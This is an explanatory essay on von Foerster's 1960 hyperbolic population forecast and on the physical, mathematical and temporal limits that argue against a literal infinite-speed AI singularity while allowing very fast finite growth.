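For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science* this year, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern says population stopped exceeding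 the formula's figures around 1993, in remarks that appear in Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026).

Yet the growth rate of the world's population had peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year according to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula still looked right for thirty years after that because the population had first grown faster than the formula predicted. The formula's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.6% in 1963. Real growth was well above this, and by 1970 the population was some 12% larger than the formula gave. Then real growth slowed while the formula's rate kept rising. The two rates crossed in the mid-1970s, and over the next two decades the formula's population figure caught up with the real one.

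The good match around 1990 is therefore poor evidence for the law behind the curve. Under that law, the growth rate rises with the population, but by 1990 the actual growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. Each doubling should also take less time than the one before. The population passed one billion around 1800, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022, so the doublings took about 127, 47 and 48 years. The curve reaches eight billion in 2003.

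### Why growth slowed

Some academics wrote to *Science* at the time to call the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, says in the same article that von Foerster misunderstood where population growth comes from. Growth had sped up because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, not because families had begun having many more. Once most children survive, that source of extra growth runs out.

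Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*) that nobody could ever have expected the hyperbola to work as a real forecast, because women can bear only a limited number of children. The curve implies population growth of 14% a year in 2020, far more than human fertility has ever produced.

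Fertility fell instead. According to *Are we doomed?* by Runciman, Luxembourg was the only country in 1950 where women had fewer than two children on average. Fertility in about half of all countries is now below the level that keeps a population steady. Von Foerster and his students had wanted a fall like this. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant as a thermostat does temperature, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. MacEachern puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. No government designed the mechanism, though some tried coercion. In Ediev's view the peoplo-stat was already built in, because people almost everywhere say in surveys that they want about two children.

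### Did the authors mean it?

Several hints in the paper suggest that its authors did not expect infinitely many people. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing. The authors also ran the formula backwards to a population of one and dated this hypothetical Adam to about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe. Their warning that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" requires only a large finite population. Their curve reaches one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before it reaches infinity.

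However, von Foerster never admitted to joking. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern went through his papers and concluded that he was a trained stage magician who stayed in character, defending the article against critics and then never writing about human population again. He once sent *Science* a withering reply to a letter he took for an attack, then had to rewrite his reply in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. *Time*'s *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* credited him with "earnest and scholarly equations", but according to *Tiroler Tageszeitung* the magazine also told its readers that he did not really believe in an infinite population. He wanted to show that any population growing this way must end in catastrophe. MacEachern thinks his intentions are still not fully known. Most likely, he ​meant the date as showmanship and the feedback between population size and growth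 as a serious hypothesis.

On 13 November 2026, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Commentators writing this autumn criticized the extrapolation more than the mathematics. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science. Cohen adds that nobody in 1960 could have known that growth would peak only a few years later. Birchenall also finds no mathematical error, but thinks von Foerster turned a temporary demographic change into a timeless law. Birchenall warns against doing the same with artificial intelligence, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

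To make the point in the other direction, Birchenall extended Japan's present population decline of 0.77% a year to the whole world and announced that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would still leave about two million people on that date.)

### A feedback that was real for a time

Ediev does not dismiss the curve altogether. He thinks its fit may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, knowledge improves survival, and better survival produces more people. The economist Michael Kremer had turned this idea into a testable model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has three steps:

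1. For most of history, better technology did not make people richer for long. They had more surviving children until incomes fell back to subsistence, so the size of the population followed the level of technology.
2. Everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people means twice as many ideas, and technology grows at a rate proportional to the population.
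3. The population therefore also grows at a rate proportional to its own size, as on von Foerster's curve.

Kremer compared the world's population with its growth rate from the Stone Age to the twentieth century. Over most of that time, each extra billion people came with about half a percentage point more annual growth, close to what von Foerster's curve implies. He also compared five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ordering fits the model, but five regions are a very small sample, and they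 differed in crops, animals and climate as well as in size.

The infinity results from assuming that step 1 of Kremer's model holds forever. It stops holding once incomes rise far enough, because richer people choose to have fewer children, and extra output no longer leads to more people. Kremer included this in a fuller version of the model, in which population growth first rises and then falls.

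### How much does anyone know about ancient populations?

The evidence for the feedback depends on population figures that are weak for most of the past two thousand years. Von Foerster's curve, which matched his 24 sources, gives about 95 million people in the year 1. Later estimates run from about 170 million to more than 300 million.

Kremer took many of his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane objects that many of the atlas's numbers are little better than guesses. He also finds that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their impression of its economy. If an economist then uses those numbers to show that population and technology rose together, the result partly reflects the assumption McEvedy and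 Jones made in estimating them.

Better data also shorten the period that a hyperbola fits. Ediev finds an extraordinarily good match from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century, or 350 of the original 2,000 years. The physicist Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years, then gradually accelerated, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030. The acceleration before 1700 was also uneven. According to Birchenall, someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the invention of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

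The date is not very firm, even among hyperbolic models. Readers of *End of the world in 2026?*, on the website Physics of Risk, can change the constants and see that a date around 2100, with k at 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

### One hyperbola or several exponentials?

Population growth has slowed, but long-run growth can also be measured by economic output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a curve to the past twelve thousand years of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. His model belongs to the hyperbolic family but adds random shocks, so that wars, plagues and lucky inventions can push growth off course. It gives a range of dates when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047.

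Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or any other year, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. He reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods, so small changes can build up into an explosion or a collapse. If the old pattern returned, he would expect a large but finite burst of growth, with AI as the most plausible cause. AI would restore Kremer's broken link, since an economy can build more machines to produce ideas even when its people have fewer children.

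The economist Robin Hanson had fitted a different curve to similar figures in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. World output doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunters and about every 900 years among farmers, and in the industrial era it doubles within years. A sum of exponentials like this never becomes infinite, but growth could still speed up sharply. Each era grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. With only two such transitions to go on, Hanson took this as a weak hint that another era might begin within a century, with a doubling time of days.

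The two curves differ most over the farming era. Roodman's implies that the growth rate rose gradually over those thousands of years, while Hanson's implies that it stayed roughly constant until industry began to take over. The data are also worst for this era. Early figures for world output are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence, so they are no more reliable than the population estimates. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the numbers before about 1500 cannot support the claim of steady acceleration, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a single change with causes of its own. Yakovenko's long exponential phase gives some support to Hanson and Garfinkel, though it is based on the same kind of numbers.

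All these writers accept that growth accelerated after 1700, and the evidence for this does not depend on guesses about ancient populations. Population growth rose from a small fraction of 1% a year to more than 2% within about 260 years, then began to fall about sixty years before the date predicted for infinite population. Hanson's figures imply a far larger change over the whole of history, with growth about ten thousand times as fast under industry as among hunters, but his equations do not reach infinity at any date.

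## What is the strongest case that progress cannot become infinitely fast?

The population curve failed because richer families stopped having more children, which broke the feedback driving it. Someone who expects a literal singularity in AI can reply that machines can't break the feedback in this way. A stronger case has to apply to any technology that speeds up its own improvement. It draws on how infinities have turned out in other sciences, the physical limits of computing and expansion, and the time that each improvement takes.

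### When a model predicts infinity

Around 1900, the standard theory of heat and light implied that a hot oven holds more energy at each higher frequency of light, and so infinite energy in total. Nobody concluded that ovens hold infinite energy, and Max Planck's formula of 1900 gives a finite total. He derived it by assuming that the vibrating charges in the oven's walls, which exchange energy with the light, can hold energy only in whole packets, with larger packets at higher frequencies. The older theory remained accurate at low frequencies, where radio astronomers still use it.

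The Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air, may provide a recent example. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument that these equations can produce a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled, though its formal evaluation will take time. Even if the argument holds up, it gives no reason to expect infinite speeds in real water. The equations model water as perfectly continuous, but it consists of molecules, so they stop describing it at small enough scales.

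Ord suggests reading models of recursive self-improvement in the same way, as Solomonoff read his own. On this reading, some factor missing from the model must become dominant before the date t*.

This argument is weak as a proof because it generalises from past cases, and a believer in infinite progress can always claim that AI will be the exception. Some infinities also come only from the choice of measure, and the real process can continue past them. Ord mentions the first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, which contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and that nothing became infinite there.

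The argument also doesn't limit how far a model holds before it fails. According to Ord, hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth would, but not necessarily at a lower level. Finding out how high the curve could go requires looking at what a computer can physically do.

### How much could one kilogram compute?

The physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer erasing one bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The information cannot vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so a chip drawing 1,000 watts can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second. If such a chip performs 10^16 operations a second and erases a thousand bits in each, its efficiency can double only about 15 more times before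 reaching this limit.

That ceiling is fairly close, but a different type of computer could avoid it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps, so it never has to erase anything. Engineers have built electronic circuits of this kind that give off much less heat. Landauer's limit therefore restricts the energy efficiency of conventional chips but doesn't cap the speed of every possible computer.

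To find a cap on speed, Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, turned to the Margolus-Levitin bound. This is a theorem about how quickly a physical system can change from one state into another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind. A short proof appears in *Spacetime foam* (2008):

1. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of states with different energies. Let p_n be the share of the state with energy E_n, counted from the lowest possible level so that no energy is negative. The average energy is E.
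2. After a time t, the system is fully distinguishable from its starting state only if two sums are both zero: the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) and the sum of p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). Here ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π.
3. For every x that is not negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting E_n t/ħ in place of x and averaging over all the energies makes the cosine and sine terms zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h.

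The time t is therefore at least h/4E, so a system with energy E can make at most 4E/h changes per second. More energy raises this limit. Splitting the energy among many parallel processors doesn't change the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

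A computer at that limit would have converted all of its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors. Correcting them means erasing bits, and Landauer's limit sets a minimum on the heat this releases. The machine could get rid of the heat only if it made no more than one error in 10^10 operations. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun, would have to flow through a box the size of a laptop. Lloyd took this as a sign that real machines would have to run well below the limit. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimated about 10^40 operations a second.

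We can estimate how far current hardware is from these figures by assuming that an AI chip performs 10^16 operations a second, a round number for fast, low-precision arithmetic, and weighs about a kilogram with its packaging and cooling.

| Limit for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doublings above 10^16 | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | 80 | 80 years | 6.6 years |
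| Entire mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 115 | 115 years | 9.6 years |

The result depends little on the assumed chip. An arithmetic operation consists of many elementary logical operations, and if it takes a thousand, the chip starts ten doublings closer to the physical limit. Lloyd started from a laptop of around the year 2000 that performed 10^10 operations a second. He estimated that reaching the limit would take 250 years at the historical pace of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely to last that long.

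A limit of this size rules out infinity but still leaves room for enormous progress. In the four-year series adapted from Solomonoff, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, computers would pass the 115th doubling about 3 × 10^−27 seconds before the series reaches infinity. No machine could keep to the series that far, because light needs a third of a nanosecond to cross a ten-centimetre computer.

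Many models of automated research are about software, which can improve even if the number of chips stays fixed. But software efficiency also has a ceiling, at least for any fixed task. If a program now takes 10^20 operations to do a task, no improvement can reduce that below one operation, so the program can become at most 10^20 times as efficient, which is about 66 doublings. A real task would need far more than one operation, so the true ceiling is lower.

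### Does energy really limit speed?

The Margolus-Levitin bound restricts how fast a system can reach a distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a gap in the argument that this bound also limits computing speed. The argument assumes that every logical operation requires such a change of state.

Jordan described a quantum computer for which the assumption is false. Part of the machine acts as a clock that records which operation comes next. The clock is in a quantum state spread over a stretch about as long as the whole computation, rather than at one definite step as in an ordinary computer. When the clock advances by one step, its new state overlaps almost completely with the old one, so the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states whether it performs a thousand operations or a billion. The timing of each operation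 is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the operations still happen in the right order.

In this design, the number of operations per second for each unit of energy grows in proportion to the length of the computation, without limit. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap the speed of a computer. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, repeats his caveat. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still uses the bound to derive a maximum number of operations from a system's energy.

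Jordan writes that it "seems unlikely" that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. In his design, if the interactions between the parts have a fixed strength, the ratio of speed to energy is unlimited but the speed is not. He also shows that computing speed is limited if signals have a maximum speed and bits have a maximum density, because two neighbouring bits cannot take part in the same operation faster than a signal can travel between them. If bits sit on atoms about 10^−10 metres apart and signals move at the speed of light, each operation takes at least 3 × 10^−19 seconds. A kilogram holds about 10^25 atoms, which limits the total to about 10^43 operations a second, or 90 doublings above the assumed chip. This estimate does not use the Margolus-Levitin bound, but it does assume that nobody can pack bits more tightly than atoms.

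The most general limit on packing is the Bekenstein bound. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this is about 10^42 bits, far more than the 2 × 10^31 that Lloyd calculates for a kilogram of pure radiation in the same space. The bound shrinks with the radius. When the kilogram has collapsed into a black hole 1.5 × 10^−27 metres in radius, it can hold only 4 × 10^16 bits. Jordan warns against simply combining such a density with the speed of light to get an ultimate clock speed, because ordinary ideas of distance may fail where gravity and quantum effects are both strong. The exact maximum speed of a kilogram of matter is therefore less certain than the figure of 5.4 × 10^50 makes it look.

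A machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states. If it runs by fixed rules with no new input, it must eventually stop or repeat itself, so its abilities can't grow forever unless it keeps getting bigger.

### Expansion at the speed of light

A civilization spreading out from Earth cannot travel faster than light, so after t years it can occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light years, whose volume grows as t³. If matter and energy are spread evenly, the resources within its reach grow no faster than t³.

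Cubic growth eventually falls behind even steady exponential growth of 1% a year. Between year 100 and year 200, the volume grows eightfold. The growth rate is 3/t, so it falls from 3% a year after a century to 0.3% a year after a millennium.

Real matter comes in clumps, so the resources reached by expansion could briefly grow faster than the cube of time, but this doesn't help much. Ord points out that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Using all of them would add fewer than 38 doublings, and light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy.

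Beyond the galaxy, the expansion of the universe sets a further limit. Distant galaxies are moving away from us ever faster, and there is a horizon beyond which no signal sent today can ever arrive. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, worked out how much computing this leaves for the entire future:

1. Machines that leave now at the speed of light can send energy home only if they collect it within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume. The expansion also weakens the energy on its way back, leaving an eighth of what they send. The usable total is therefore 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.
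2. The horizon gives off an extremely faint radiation with a temperature of roughly 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. Keeping a computer colder than this would use up energy constantly, so each bit costs at least kT ln 2 at that temperature.
3. Dividing the energy by the cost per bit gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Lloyd had earlier estimated how many operations everything in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, and his figure, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, was of similar size.

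The number 1.35 × 10^120 is about 2^399. At one doubling every 18 months, 399 doublings take just under 600 years, which is the longest that Krauss and Starkman think Moore's law could last for any civilisation. At one doubling a month, they would take 33 years. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, and that processing each bit uses at least Landauer's minimum energy, which a reversible computer might avoid for part of its work. But a limit 10^100 times higher would allow only 332 more doublings. Exponential growth reaches any finite limit quickly, and hyperbolic growth reaches it before the date when the growth would become infinite.

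### Infinitely many improvements in a finite time

A ceiling on computing speed does not by itself keep the rate of progress finite, so ruling out infinitely fast progress requires an argument about time. For example, 1 − √(1 − t) never rises above 1, but its rate of change becomes infinite at t = 1.

The growth equations treat improvement as a continuous flow, but real feedback comes in rounds. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps. A round of AI research takes much longer, because someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next round.

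Let T_n be the generation time of the nth round and ΔA_n the gain in A from that round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite on a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about infinitely many steps.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up without bound.

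If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and A grows past every level.

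Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the next value has more than 600 digits. But the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up without limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is almost the same as 1/n for the first thousand rounds, and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink but still add up without limit, while the times add up to about 100.6 years, so A becomes infinite at that point despite far weaker improvements.

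If each generation takes some minimum time, however short, A cannot become infinite in a finite time. With a minimum of one week, for example, at most 52 generations fit into a year. Suppose A starts at 10 and each weekly generation squares it, which is much faster growth than doubling. A is 10^1024 after ten weeks and has about 4.5 quadrillion digits after a year, but it is still finite then and at every later date.

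In this example the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though the generation time stays at one week. During the tenth week A doubles about 1,700 times, or once every six minutes on average, and the following week it does so twice as often. Ord therefore insists on distinguishing doubling time from generation time, since the doubling time can shrink towards zero without growth ever reaching infinity.

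A minimum generation time also limits the average rate of progress toward a ceiling, which the ceiling alone does not. If A can never exceed some level and every round takes at least a week, the average rate of progress over a round cannot exceed that level per week.

### How short could a round become?

The theorem does not establish that a minimum generation time exists. A defender of the literal view can argue that faster AI researchers shorten every delay, so the generation time keeps falling in proportion to their speed. The generation time falls this way in the four-year series.

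The reply is reasonable for time spent thinking, but other parts of the loop are harder to shorten. Ord lists feedback loops that take decades, such as designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and others that take months, such as finding a better way to train a model from scratch. A few take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. He expects these fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, and he thinks every loop will eventually reach some minimum time.

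Physics supports the claim that progress can't become infinitely fast. A whole computer can't respond to a change until a signal has crossed it, which takes at least a third of a nanosecond in a ten-centimetre computer. A smaller computer can respond faster, but a computer of a given mass can shrink only to a certain size before it becomes a black hole. This doesn't show that the practical minimum is a week or a month, but even a minimum of a nanosecond rules out infinitely fast progress.

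The length of the minimum matters for everything else. Take the four-year series again, and suppose that no doubling can last less than a week. Counting 52 weeks to the year:

1. The first seven doublings take 104, 52, 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and 1.625 weeks. After 206 weeks the computers are 128 times as fast as at the start.
2. The eighth doubling would take 0.81 weeks, which is below the minimum, so it takes a full week, and so does every later one.
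3. At the four-year mark, where the original series reaches infinity, the computers have completed eight doublings and are 256 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every week.

The next table repeats the calculation for other minimums. The last column gives the time needed for 115 doublings, which would take the assumed chip to the limit for a kilogram of matter used entirely as energy.

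| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at the four-year mark | Time to 115 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | Just under 4 years |
| One day | 2,048 times the start | 4.3 years |
| One week | 256 times the start | 6 years |
| One month | 64 times the start | 13 years |
| One year | 8 times the start | 116 years |

With a minimum of one day, progress cannot become infinitely fast, but the computers reach the physical limit only about three months later than with no minimum. With a minimum of one year, reaching it takes more than a century. The series ignores the growing difficulty of research and assumes that engineers could build machines at the physical limit, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show that any minimum rules out infinitely fast progress, and that how dramatic the growth could be depends on the minimum's length.

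### A fixed delay in the standard model

In the economic model of automated research, better software joins the research effort instantly. Li and colleagues changed only this assumption. In their version, software needs a time D to go into use, so the research labour available today depends on the quality that the software had D ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ.

The factor A(t)^(1−β) still depends on the present, because the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on how many ideas people have already found. If D = 0 and r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a finite date, as before, but any fixed delay above zero prevents this, however large r is.

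The proof uses a substitution. If B = A^β, the equation becomes

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant. Suppose D is three months. During the first three months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start, which are known and finite. B therefore grows by a finite amount. During the next three months, the right-hand side depends on the values just calculated, which are also finite, and so on for every later period. Infinity would have to appear within one of these periods, and it cannot.

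Growth is still very fast. When r is above 1, log A eventually grows exponentially, multiplying by r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. This is the same double exponential growth that the A log A law preferred by Kurzweil produces, but here it arises for every r above 1, without the exponents having to balance precisely. Ord makes the same point about growth in rounds, where finite growth faster than any exponential becomes the normal case instead of a rare one.

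The paper is a preprint from October 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed, although the step-by-step argument for a finite A is simple enough to check by hand. The theorem also covers only a delay of fixed length, in a model where all the research labour comes from delayed software. Ord shows that the infinity can return if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough. Li and colleagues state that the proof does not apply to a system with an additional feedback channel that works instantly.

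No physical channel is instant, since even a program that improves itself while running needs time to carry out the change. But with a delay of only seconds, growth could follow the undelayed equation very closely, as if heading for infinity, until the doubling time had shrunk to about the length of the delay. Like the one-day minimum in the table, a very short delay rules out little besides infinitely fast progress.

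### The best defence of infinite computation

The physical limits all depend on what kind of universe we live in. Two physicists have described universes that allow an unlimited total amount of thought or computation.

Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life could think forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. In his account, a mind's speed is proportional to its temperature, and the rate at which it uses energy is proportional to the square of its temperature. Colder minds therefore think more slowly but use less energy per thought. Suppose a mind cools so that its speed falls as 1/t. The number of its thoughts grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, while the total energy it uses approaches a finite limit, like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. A finite store of energy would thus be enough for infinitely many thoughts. Dyson added long periods of hibernation because such a cold mind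 could not otherwise get rid of its waste heat.

This is a serious argument for infinite thought, but it doesn't support infinitely fast progress, because the speed of thinking falls towards zero and the total becomes infinite only after infinite time. The plan also requires the universe to cool without limit. Observations since 1998 indicate that the expansion is accelerating, and the radiation from the resulting horizon sets a lowest practical temperature, below which the energy needed for each thought stops falling. In earlier work, Krauss and Starkman concluded that, if consciousness is a form of computation, any civilisation in an accelerating universe has a finite lifetime.

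Frank Tipler's theory comes much closer to what the literal view requires, and it is the only case of literally infinite progress that Sandberg could find. Tipler assumed that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse. If it shrinks faster in some directions than in others, the resulting temperature differences provide a supply of energy that grows without limit as the collapse continues. Computers could then run ever faster and complete infinitely many operations before the final moment.

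The scenario even avoids the objection about generation times. Each round has a minimum length because signals need time to cross the machine, but in a collapsing universe all distances shrink towards zero, so the rounds could shorten without limit. Memory could also grow if the available energy rose faster than the radius fell, since the Bekenstein bound depends on the product of the two. Tipler therefore had a physical mechanism for satisfying both of Ord's conditions, and no model of AI research includes one.

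Tipler's scenario requires a universe that collapses, but astronomers observe one whose expansion is accelerating, and that expansion will not turn into a collapse unless whatever drives it changes. The last and most productive stages would also take place at densities where, as Lloyd notes of far smaller objects, physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity that they do not have. General relativity predicts the infinity at the end of the collapse, but physicists expect the theory to fail under those conditions. Even if everything worked as Tipler hoped, the final moment would be billions of years away, and faster AI research this century would not bring it closer, because the collapse of the universe would set the date.

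## Does ruling out infinity also rule out an intelligence explosion?

If every round of improvement takes some minimum time, progress cannot become infinitely fast. In two January 2018 posts on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten concluded from this that progress cannot be explosive either.

The first, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, rejects a literal singularity. Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting one, although Solomonoff's equations had been in print for more than thirty years. He also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially and, correctly, that even "ordinary" super-exponential growth does not lead to a literal singularity. In his second post, a day later, he said he had ruled out "the possibility of faster-than-exponential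 growth" and took plain exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. But his argument against infinity did not rule out super-exponential growth that stays finite, which he had mentioned the day before.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a "strong singularity" as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time, and a "weak singularity" as machine intelligence merely exceeding human intelligence. A strong singularity guarantees a weak one, because a quantity approaching infinity passes every finite level. But ruling out a strong singularity does not rule out a weak one, since machines could become a thousand times as capable as people and then stop improving.

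Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the claim about super-exponential growth in a comment under Felten's first post. He wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over a longer period almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates it would double in about 69,000 years, 6,900 years, 690 years and 70 years. Christiano accepted that growth rates can't keep rising forever, and that progress will almost certainly slow before it meets any fundamental limit. He questioned whether technology has already reached its limits, or whether there is still room for growth of 10% or even 100% a year. He thought most people would call a large enough increase a singularity.

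The earliest of Christiano's growth rates are based on very unreliable population figures, and population growth has been falling since the 1960s, so history can't show that growth will speed up again. But super-exponential growth has happened at least once, over the past few centuries, without anything becoming infinite.

### A thousandfold gain before the model fails

Ord defends hyperbolic models, but not their prediction of infinite progress. He argues that a hyperbola might describe AI progress for only a short time but over a very large range of capability. If it predicts progress over that range better than an exponential does, and explains why progress is speeding up, it has succeeded as a model, whatever happens afterwards.

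Li and colleagues' illustrative curve is a good test case. It has ε = 0.39, starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

1. On this curve, n doublings take 16.65 × (1 − 2^(−0.39n)) months.
2. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, therefore take about 15.5 months. The first five take 12.3 months and the next five only 3.2. The law could fail completely a month before its infinity and still have described a thousandfold gain.
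3. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, which removes the infinity. The sixth doubling takes 1.02 months, so the minimum doesn't affect it. The seventh would take 0.78 months, so it takes a full month instead, as does every later one.
4. The first six doublings take 13.4 months and the next four take a month each, for a total of about 17.4 months.

The minimum puts off the thousandfold gain by less than two months. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would take 45.

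This calculation assumes a law that nobody has shown AI research would follow through ten doublings. The quantity that grows is software efficiency, not intelligence.

The calculation also assumes that ten doublings are possible. The next table shows when the same curve would reach different ceilings.

| Ceiling, relative to the start | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Accelerating law | Accelerating law, no doubling under one month |
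|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14.9 months | 9.9 months | 9.9 months |
| About 1,000 times (ten doublings) | 45 months | 15.5 months | 17.4 months |
| About 1 million times (twenty doublings) | 90 months | 16.6 months | 27.4 months |

With a ceiling at ten times the starting level, acceleration saves only five months, and the one-month minimum never applies. Even this overstates the acceleration, because it assumes growth runs at full speed until it hits the ceiling. If the ceiling instead slows progress gradually, multiplying the growth rate by 1 − A/10 with the starting level set at 1, the growth rate peaks only about a fifth above where it began, when the software is 2.8 times as good as at the start, and then falls. An observer with noisy data could easily miss the acceleration. With a gradual ceiling at a million times the starting level, the growth rate would rise almost a hundredfold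 before it fell.

So the same law, with infinity removed in every case, gives either a barely visible speed-up or a violent one.

### Is there only a factor of ten left?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the ceiling is low. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape towards a fixed ceiling. The two curves are nearly identical at first, but by the time the logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is about 15% higher. Modis takes this as the latest point at which an exponential can have its "knee", where growth begins to look explosive. A quantity at 13% of its ceiling can grow less than eightfold before reaching it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis therefore estimates that about one order of magnitude of growth remains after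 Kurzweil's knee.

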